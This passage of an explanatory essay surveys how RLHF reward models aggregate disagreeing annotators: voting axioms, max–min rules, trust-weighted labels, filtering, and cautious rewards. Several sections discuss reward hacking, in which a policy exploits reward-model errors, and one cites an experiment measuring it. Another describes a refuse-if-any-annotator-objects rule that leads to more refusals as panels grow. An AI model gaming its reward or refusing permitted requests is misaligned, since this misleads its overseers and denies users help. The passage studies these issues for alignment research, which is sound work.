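Max–min can produce a better result when a compromise exists. Suppose a fourth response had a reward of 0.1 for both groups, so that neither group disliked it. Max–min would select that response, while averaging would still select A, which has a mean reward of 0.2.

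The outcome also depends on where the developer applies the minimum. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate each group's average reward over everything the policy writes, then train the policy to raise the lower average. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time has an average of 0 for both groups, which is higher than −0.9, so their method would mix A and B. A developer who takes the minimum for every response, or who must choose one reply to a prompt, would still get the evasive reply.

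GPT-4 judged the trained policies according to each group's taste. For one pair of groups, the max–min policy beat the starting model in 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60% for the second. A policy trained on a single reward from equally large groups beat it in 56% and 52%. The max–min policy also did better for both groups in the other two pairs, but it narrowed the gap between groups in only one of those pairs. Each test used only 50 prompts.

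Shirali and colleagues raise the deeper objection that max–min's choice can change even when the predicted votes don't. Comparisons determine only the differences between a group's rewards, so adding 0.2 to every reward of the larger group changes no predicted vote. In the example, this raises B's minimum to −0.8 and leaves the evasive reply's at −0.9, so B now wins. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' rewards avoid this problem.

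Park and colleagues justify their family of rules with six axioms. Under one, adding the same constant to everyone's rewards changes nothing, which is a weaker requirement than allowing a separate constant for each group. Under another, the Pigou–Dalton principle, moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one never counts as a loss. Rules with a positive α violate this principle. At α = 1, two people with rewards of 1 and −1 get a combined reward of 0.43, which falls to 0 if both rewards become 0.

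### What voting theory requires

Voting rules use only the order of each person's preferences, so they avoid having to compare one person's rewards with another's. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, judge reward learning by four axioms from voting theory:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one response to another, it ranks higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, it is the result.
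- **Majority consistency:** a response that most people rank first comes first.
- **Winner monotonicity:** moving the winner up in someone's ranking doesn't make it lose.

When a reward model can give any score to any response, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses as Borda count does, so it satisfies Pareto optimality but can violate both majority axioms. Ge and colleagues prove that it can also violate Pareto optimality when rewards are linear, meaning that the model scores a response by a weighted sum of fixed features, using one set of weights.

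In their proof, 60% of people rank three responses in the order X, Y, Z and 40% rank them in reverse. X has features (2, 1), Y has (1, 1) and Z has (0, 0). The best-fitting model gives the first feature a weight of 0.27 and the second a weight of 0. They then add a near-copy of each response. The copy of Z has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. Everyone prefers it to Z, the majority because they value the second feature and the minority because they dislike the first. If the copies are similar enough, the model still scores the copy of Z below Z, because its scores depend almost entirely on the first feature. Correcting this error would improve the fit very little, since the two responses have nearly the same reward, and would worsen it elsewhere.

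In this construction the mistaken reward gap is tiny, so it would hardly affect a policy under ordinary optimisation, but best-of-N sampling could still select the response that everyone likes less. Ge and colleagues give only theoretical results and don't measure how often trained reward models make such errors.

They also propose a rule that satisfies all four axioms. It gives first place to the response that beats the most others by majority vote, among those that a linear reward can rank first without contradicting a unanimous preference. It fills each later place the same way. The rule uses only the direction of each majority and a list of unanimous pairs, so a 51:49 vote has the same effect as a 98:2 vote, and the resulting ranking, like majority labels, doesn't show how many people disagreed.

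Violating an axiom isn't always a fault. In the example with two groups, 60% of people prefer the evasive reply to B, so pairwise majority consistency requires it to rank above B, but the mean ranks it below. The larger group gains only 0.1 from the evasive reply, while the smaller group loses 1.9, so the mean's ranking is more reasonable if the two groups' rewards are comparable. Pareto optimality allows the evasive reply to win, because no other response is better for both groups.

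Later work has looked for practical compromises. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency less often than linear Bradley–Terry training, including when the votes contain cycles. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites a 2025 result showing that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can limit the influence of near-duplicate responses.

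### A jury of reward models

Freedman combines personal rewards with explicit voting. The language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule selects one. When public values change, the developer recruits new people, fits their weights and adds them to the pool of jurors without retraining the shared functions.

Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. This prevents near-duplicates from splitting the vote. If the language model wrote two versions of A, the 60% who like A might split evenly between them, and B would win a plurality vote with 40% against 30% for each version. Under instant-runoff voting, one version of A drops out and the other wins with 60%.

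To test the pipeline, Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries by weighting six moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity. Rewards fitted to 20 comparisons per person ordered 86–91% of response pairs correctly. Juries of 30 simulated people then chose answers to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, the answer chosen most often was the same under all four voting rules in seven of the nine combinations of century and question. When the jury mixed the centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. The choice of rule therefore seems to matter most when people disagree most, although Freedman wrote the weights by hand and tested only three questions.

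A developer can inspect the jurors' ballots, so the pipeline keeps more of the disagreement than a pooled reward does. But a ballot records only which option a juror ranks higher, not by how much. A juror with rewards of 0.01 for A and 0 for B casts the same vote as one with rewards of 5 and 0. Jurors with weak preferences can therefore produce the same divided ballots as jurors with strong ones. To tell these juries apart, the developer would have to save the rewards too.

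### Learning whom to trust

All these methods assume that annotators report their true preferences. Park and colleagues show how one person could exploit the minimum rule if annotators gave probabilities. Suppose she gives A a probability of 0.6 and everyone else gives it 0.2. The lowest probabilities are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B, which the rule rescales to 1/3 and 2/3. If she exaggerates and gives A 13/15, the lowest probability for B falls to 2/15. The rule then gives A 0.6, which matches her true opinion, however many people disagree. Park and colleagues propose charging each annotator for the loss that her report causes the others, which would make honesty her best strategy.

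Another approach is to estimate each annotator's honesty from her votes. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value t to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t × (r(A) − r(B)))).

The rewards are the same for everyone, but each annotator has her own t. If t is positive, her votes tend to follow the shared reward, and if it is near zero, they carry little information. If t is negative, the model inverts her labels, so her vote for B counts as evidence for A.

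Inversion works well against consistent sabotage. In simulated robot tasks where one of four annotators always favoured the worse behaviour, a robot arm trained with this method succeeded about 85% of the time on one task, roughly twice the rate of the best competing method. A reliable saboteur can be more useful than someone who answers at random, because her votes, once reversed, contain information about which behaviour is better.

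The method can't identify the honest side from the votes, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust and no reward differences, so that the more numerous side determines the sign. The model learned the right reward in all 200 runs with three reliable annotators and one saboteur, but never with one reliable annotator and three saboteurs.

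For questions of taste, this procedure can count a minority's votes in favour of what the majority prefers. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and each annotator follows their own taste 80% of the time. Short answers get 56% of the pooled votes, which gives a reward gap of 0.24. If the model inverts the minority's labels, short answers get 80% of the votes and the gap grows to 1.39, the same as if every annotator had preferred short answers. Discounting by dissent would only have removed the minority's votes, without reversing them.

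This extreme result occurs only when annotators oppose the shared reward on most comparisons. An annotator who differs from the majority only about humour would probably keep a positive trust value. In the simulations, annotators who reversed a quarter or half of their judgments at random received trust values near zero or slightly above it, so the model reduced their influence without inverting their votes.

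A developer cannot distinguish a saboteur from an honest annotator with exactly opposite values by their votes alone, because both vote with the same probabilities on every pair. If the shared reward gap is 1, a saboteur with t = −1 votes for A 27% of the time, and so does an honest annotator whose own reward gap is −1. A mixture model could represent either one as a separate group, but the developer would still have to decide whether that group should count.

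That decision requires outside evidence, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest external anchors as future work. One could add control pairs that people with very different values would judge alike, such as a clear answer and a string of nonsense. Suppose honest annotators choose the clear answer 95% of the time and saboteurs choose the nonsense 95% of the time. On five such pairs, a saboteur would have a 98% chance of choosing the nonsense at least four times. An honest annotator's chance would be about 3 in 100,000, whatever her taste in length or humour. A saboteur who recognised the control pairs could still answer them honestly and lie about everything else.

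## Turning contested judgments into a training signal

A reward model can keep the annotators' disagreement as a distribution or as separate group rewards, but most training algorithms need one number for each response. Converting to that number can erase the disagreement, even if every earlier step preserved it. Martin observed the same weakness in Smets's rule for converting beliefs to betting odds in evidence theory.

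Martin also describes a rule that can choose a set of answers instead of a single one. It uses Jousselme's distance to compare the combined opinion with complete certainty in each set, and the sensible choice is the closest set. Suppose every annotator puts 0.9 on one response and the developer averages the masses. If 60% favour A, the average is 0.41 from certainty in A and 0.46 from certainty in "A or B", so the decision is A. If the votes divide evenly, the distances are 0.50 and 0.45, so the decision is "A or B". The decision changes from "A or B" to A when about 56% of annotators favour A.

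A developer could read "A or B" as an instruction not to reward either response over the other. But a panel could lead to that decision because it is torn or because it is uninformed, so the decision alone doesn't show what to do next. The developer could drop the pair, give it less weight, lower the reward for contested responses, reward a response that allows for the disagreement, or leave the choice to a person or a written rule.

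### Dropping disputed items

Filtering removed about half of all annotations from the standard release of *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with three annotators for each response and added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points on a scale from 0 to 4. They then kept the three annotations that agreed most. The company that supplied the annotators also removed work by people who often disagreed with others. Finally, the researchers deleted about 10% of the samples because the remaining scores still differed by more than two points. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791.

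Clearer instructions explain part of that rise, but keeping only the three closest scores raises agreement even if people still disagree. Suppose half the population always gives a certain response 0 and the other half always gives it 4. If the first three annotators agree, their scores are kept. If they split two to one, two more people score the response, and at least three of the five scores must match. The dataset therefore always contains three identical scores, although two people picked at random would disagree half the time. The final filter can't detect this disagreement because the scores it checks are identical.

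Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some differences reflect individual preferences, which is one reason they tolerated gaps of up to two points. Their filtering probably also removed many real errors. In the final dataset, helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness, so annotators seem to have mainly judged whether answers were right. A reward model trained on the data scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the best result at the time. But every RewardBench item has one response marked as better, so this score doesn't show how the model treats contested pairs.

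In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared dropping disputed items with other ways of handling them. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters for each response. Raters of the same response gave different scores in 85.3% of cases. The researchers used DPO to train seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on five versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' outputs from 0 to 1.

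| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | −0.229 |
| Majority label | −0.158 |
| One rater's label | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than using majority labels did. But the treatments also produced very different amounts of data. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, and raters could have been unanimous on at most about 260 of those responses. A model trained on so few examples would probably change less, regardless of why the others were removed.

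The averaged, majority and single-rater versions are easier to compare because each has one label per response. Averaging clearly beat majority labels, even though an average also discards the disagreement. A likely reason is that three raters using a five-point scale often have no majority. If they give 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3, but Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, so the majority label could be any of the three. This would also explain why majority labels did little better than one rater's. The experiment is good evidence that majority labels discard useful information, but weaker evidence that training on the disagreement itself helped.

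In one comparison, the method of handling disagreement affected toxicity more than the choice of raters. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than models trained on men's by 0.035, while keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.084 compared with using majority labels. The evaluation measured only toxicity, so it did not test whether a model served people with minority views.

### Giving disputed items less weight

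Down-weighting keeps a disputed pair but multiplies its loss by a number such as 0.5, so that errors on it matter less. If the reward model can fit every pair separately, it still learns the same reward gap for that pair. The loss on a pair with a 60:40 split is lowest at a reward gap of 0.41, and halving the loss doesn't move that minimum.

Weights matter when pairs share features, and they can make the reward model more decisive about disputed pairs. Suppose a dataset contains two equally large sets of pairs. In the first set, 90% of annotators prefer the shorter response, and in the second, they split evenly. The reward model can learn only one reward gap between shorter and longer responses for both sets.

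| Weight on the disputed pairs | Fitted gap | Predicted share for the shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 77% |
| 0 (dropped) | 2.20 | 90% |

The model applies the fitted gap to every pair, including pairs on which people are evenly split. Its prediction for the evenly split pairs gets worse as the developer gives them less weight.

Moving the label towards 0.5 avoids this problem. If the developer keeps a share α of the vote and replaces the rest with an even split, a 60% label becomes α × 0.6 + (1 − α) × 0.5. With α = 0.5, the label becomes 55% and the gap falls to 0.20. This is the same as discounting the panel's masses and converting them into betting odds, so it shares the drawback of making firm opinions look like partial ignorance.

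### Lowering the reward of contested responses

A reward model that predicts a distribution allows the developer to lower a response's reward when its predicted rewards vary widely. The usual purpose is to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that covers several earlier methods:

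cautious reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)].

Here r is a possible reward for the response, and E is the average over the predicted distribution. A smaller β means more caution. For simplicity, the paper uses the same β as in the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, although the two could differ.

The formula is the solution to a game in which an adversary replaces the predicted distribution with a more pessimistic one. The adversary minimizes the average reward under the new distribution plus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The cautious reward is the minimum of this sum.

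Suppose a response has a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance. At β = 1,

−log((e^(−1) + e^1) / 2) = −log 1.543 = −0.43.

The adversary raises the probability of −1 from 50% to 88%. This lowers the average reward to −0.76, and adding the penalty of 0.33 for that change raises the total to −0.43.

The mean and the worst case are the two limits of the formula:

- When β is large, e^(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β + r²/(2β²). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives roughly mean − variance/(2β). The second term vanishes as β grows, which leaves the mean.
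- When β is close to 0, the lowest reward dominates the average. If that reward is r_min and has probability p, the result is close to r_min − β log p, which approaches r_min.

The expression mean − variance/(2β) is exact when rewards follow a bell curve, and some developers use it as a general rule with an adjustable penalty on the variance. The next table applies both versions to the response with a reward of +1 or −1.

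| β | Cautious reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | −0.43 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.93 | −5.00 |

At β = 0.1, the bell-curve version gives −5, which is below the worst possible reward of −1. Hahami and colleagues point out the same failure for a set of reward models that split into two groups that disagree.

The cautious reward depends only on the distribution, so a response gets −0.43 whether the panel members disagree with each other or are each torn, provided the result is the same even mix of +1 and −1. A response that people agree on gets the same reward if it is so unusual that the reward model can't predict which score they would give. Caution makes most sense in this last case, where the high score may be a mistake. Hahami and colleagues likewise write that the variance helps only if it tracks gaps in the model's knowledge.

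When the distribution describes different people, the formula determines how much weight each person's interests get. It is the same formula Park and colleagues use to combine people's rewards, with α = −1/β. Setting β to 0.1 gives α = −10, the value at which the evasive reply beat both groups' favourites. A developer who only wanted to prevent reward hacking could therefore reproduce the outcome of Zadeh's example.

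Caution also gives dissenters a lot of influence. If four annotators give a response +1 and one gives it −1, the mean is 0.6, but the cautious reward is 0.18 at β = 1 and −0.84 at β = 0.1. This influence is useful if the dissenter is a pharmacist who has noticed a dangerous dose, but not if the dissenter just dislikes bullet points.

Training several distributional reward models would help separate disagreement between people from the models' own uncertainty. If four models all predict that half of people would give +1 and half −1, the predictions match, and the spread within each one reflects disagreement between people. If two models predict that everyone would give +1 and the other two that everyone would give −1, the difference reflects the models' uncertainty. A developer could apply the penalty only to differences between the models' means, which are zero in the first case. This measure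 is rough when there are few models. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of 71%, and models that share training data may also share mistakes. Their paper contains no training experiments, so it doesn't show how well any of these penalties work in practice.

### An experiment with reward discounting

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides a score by a measure of doubt instead of subtracting a penalty:

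discounted score = mean value / (1 + λ × (a × σ_m + b × σ_h)).

In this formula, σ_m is the standard deviation across several estimates of an action's value, and σ_h is the standard deviation across annotators' rewards. Singha set λ to 2 and both weights, a and b, to 0.5. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the method halves the score.

The main test used a simple grid in which an agent moves towards a goal worth 10 points. Some squares are traps, which give a reward of 4 but count against the true objective. σ_m came from five value estimates and σ_h from three simulated annotators. In the last 100 episodes on a 10 × 10 grid, a standard agent entered traps about 4,290 times and the discounting agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%.

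The mean observed reward also fell, from 165.9 to 1.2. Most of this drop is intended, since the traps give high rewards. But a direct route to the goal would yield about 8 points, so the cautious agent probably often missed the goal or took a long route to it.

On a smaller grid, Singha removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Standard agent | 16.2 |
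| Measures both kinds of doubt but doesn't discount | 13.5 |
| Discounts only for annotator disagreement | 9 |
| Discounts only for disagreement between value estimates | 4 |
| Discounts for both | 0 |

Measuring doubt had little effect until the agent acted on it. Using annotator disagreement helped, but Singha had programmed one simulated annotator to be five times as erratic about traps as about other squares, so disagreement signaled bad actions by design. In preference data, disagreement often reflects different tastes, and the same discount would steer a policy away from anything on which people hold strong opposing views. Singha tested no language models or real annotators, and estimates that the method makes training two to three times as expensive.

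Dividing the score causes a further problem for reward models, because subtracting a constant from every reward can change which response wins. Suppose response A has a mean reward of 2 and enough doubt to halve it, while B has a reward of 1.2 and no doubt. A's score falls to 1, so B wins. Subtracting 3 from every reward doesn't change a Bradley–Terry model's predictions, but the means become −1 and −1.8. Halving A's reward now raises it to −0.5, and A wins. Singha proves that doubt lowers the score only when the mean is positive. The cautious formula avoids this problem because adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to every result.

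### Rewarding responses that allow for disagreement

Sometimes the best reply to a contested prompt is a third response that the annotators never saw. Chua and colleagues use the question of when Malaysia became independent to show how a single reward target can suppress a historically meaningful answer. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. A short reply that explains both dates would satisfy people with either event in mind.

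When one reply can't cover several views, a developer can reward each response by the share of people who accept it. Two responses that everyone accepts then get the same reward, so the reward doesn't push the policy to abandon either. In Chua and colleagues' data, acceptance was much more even than wins. The three responses to each prompt, labelled A, B and C, won on 57, 36 and 14 of the 107 prompts, but a majority accepted them on 79, 80 and 73. B received more acceptances than A in total, 220 against 212. Ties are common with three raters, so A's lead in wins may partly reflect how the researchers broke them.

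A clarifying question helps when annotators read the prompt differently, but it takes up the user's time. Suppose an answer is worth 1 to a user whose meaning it fits and 0 to anyone else, and asking first always leads to the right answer but subtracts c for the user's time. If users divide evenly between two meanings, answering at once is worth 0.5 on average, so asking is better when c is below 0.5. If 90% share one meaning, asking is better only when c is below 0.1. A fixed bonus for clarifying questions would therefore train the policy to ask too often. The developer also has to check how the reward is produced, because language-model judges tend to give such questions lower scores.

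### Sending the decision to a person or a written rule

For some disputes, someone has to decide what the policy should do. In about 1,100 MultiPref pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. At five minutes per pair, reviewing them would take about 92 hours. That is feasible for one dataset, but not for every response a policy generates during training, so reviewers would have to turn their decisions into general rules.

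Zhang and colleagues mention that developers concerned about diverse users may have a model refuse whenever any user thinks it should. This rule becomes stricter as the panel of annotators grows. If each annotator independently has a 10% chance of wanting a refusal, five annotators trigger one on 41% of prompts and 20 annotators on 88%. A rule based on the share of annotators who want a refusal would avoid this. Both rules favour some people's values over others', but they are written down, so people can object to them.

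### A record for each disputed item

A developer can still send the training algorithm one number if a fuller record stays beside it. The record proposed here is an illustration, not an established standard. It has four entries:

- **Vote shares**, with the number of people who chose each response or said they couldn't judge.
- **Ignorance**, the average mass on Ω.
- **Conflict between annotators**, the smallest possible κ for the two people who disagree most. If their masses support opposite responses, this is the amount by which those masses add up to more than 1.
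- **Likely cause**, with the evidence for it.

The vote counts show how easily a majority label could have changed. If a developer had hired only three of the five people behind a 3:2 vote, the other response would have won in three of the ten possible panels. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proves that such one-vote majorities can make rankings of AI systems change when some annotators leave. Its method gives partial credit instead, but assumes that each item has a true level of correctness, so it suits factual errors better than differences in taste.

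The ignorance and conflict entries distinguish the three panels and suggest different actions.

| Panel | Ignorance | Conflict | Reasonable next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | 0.1 | 0 | Give both responses the same reward |
| Split | 0.1 | 0.8 | Find the cause, then look for another response or apply a written rule |
| Uninformed | 1 | 0 | Ask people who know the subject |

Both entries require stated confidence and a "cannot say" option, so the developer should leave them blank if a dataset contains only single votes.

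A prompt from Zhang and colleagues' examples of disputed refusals shows how the record works. A user asks what concepts the model would include in a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses and the other engages with the idea. The judgments and response details in the rest of this example are invented.

Six annotators compare the two responses. Three firmly prefer the helpful one, two firmly prefer the refusal, and one says she can't judge. Each of the five with a preference puts 0.9 on her choice and 0.1 on Ω.

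| Entry | First version of the record |
|---|---|
| Vote shares | 3 for helping, 2 for refusing, 1 cannot say |
| Ignorance | (5 × 0.1 + 1) / 6 = 0.25 |
| Conflict | 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 |
| Likely cause | Unknown |

A majority label would hide the two votes for refusing. Even with pooled labels, a policy trained with β = 0.1 would almost always help. If the pair were dropped, the policy's behaviour would depend on what it had learned from other prompts.

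Because the conflict is high, the developer instead looks for a cause. A week later, the five annotators with firm preferences see the pair again and make the same choices, so unstable preferences are unlikely to be the cause. Their written reasons show that all five understood the request was for a game. Two preferred a refusal because they think someone could copy the other response's passage about winning over real army units. The other three consider that risk negligible. The developer records "different tolerance for risk" as the likely cause.

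The developer therefore tries a third response, which helps with the game but replaces the passage with abstract mechanics such as loyalty points. The developer asks the same five people which responses they would accept. Two accept the refusal, three the original helpful response and four the new one. The developer uses the share of people who accept each response as its reward, which gives 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy would give the new response 87% of the time, the original helpful one 12% and the refusal just under 2%.

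One annotator still rejects any help with such a game, and those rewards give her view almost no influence. The developer therefore adds her objection to the record, along with the rule behind the decision, which is to help with fictional plots but leave out methods that would work outside the fiction. If the developer later changes the rule, the record will show which training items to revise and whose judgments the old rule overrode.
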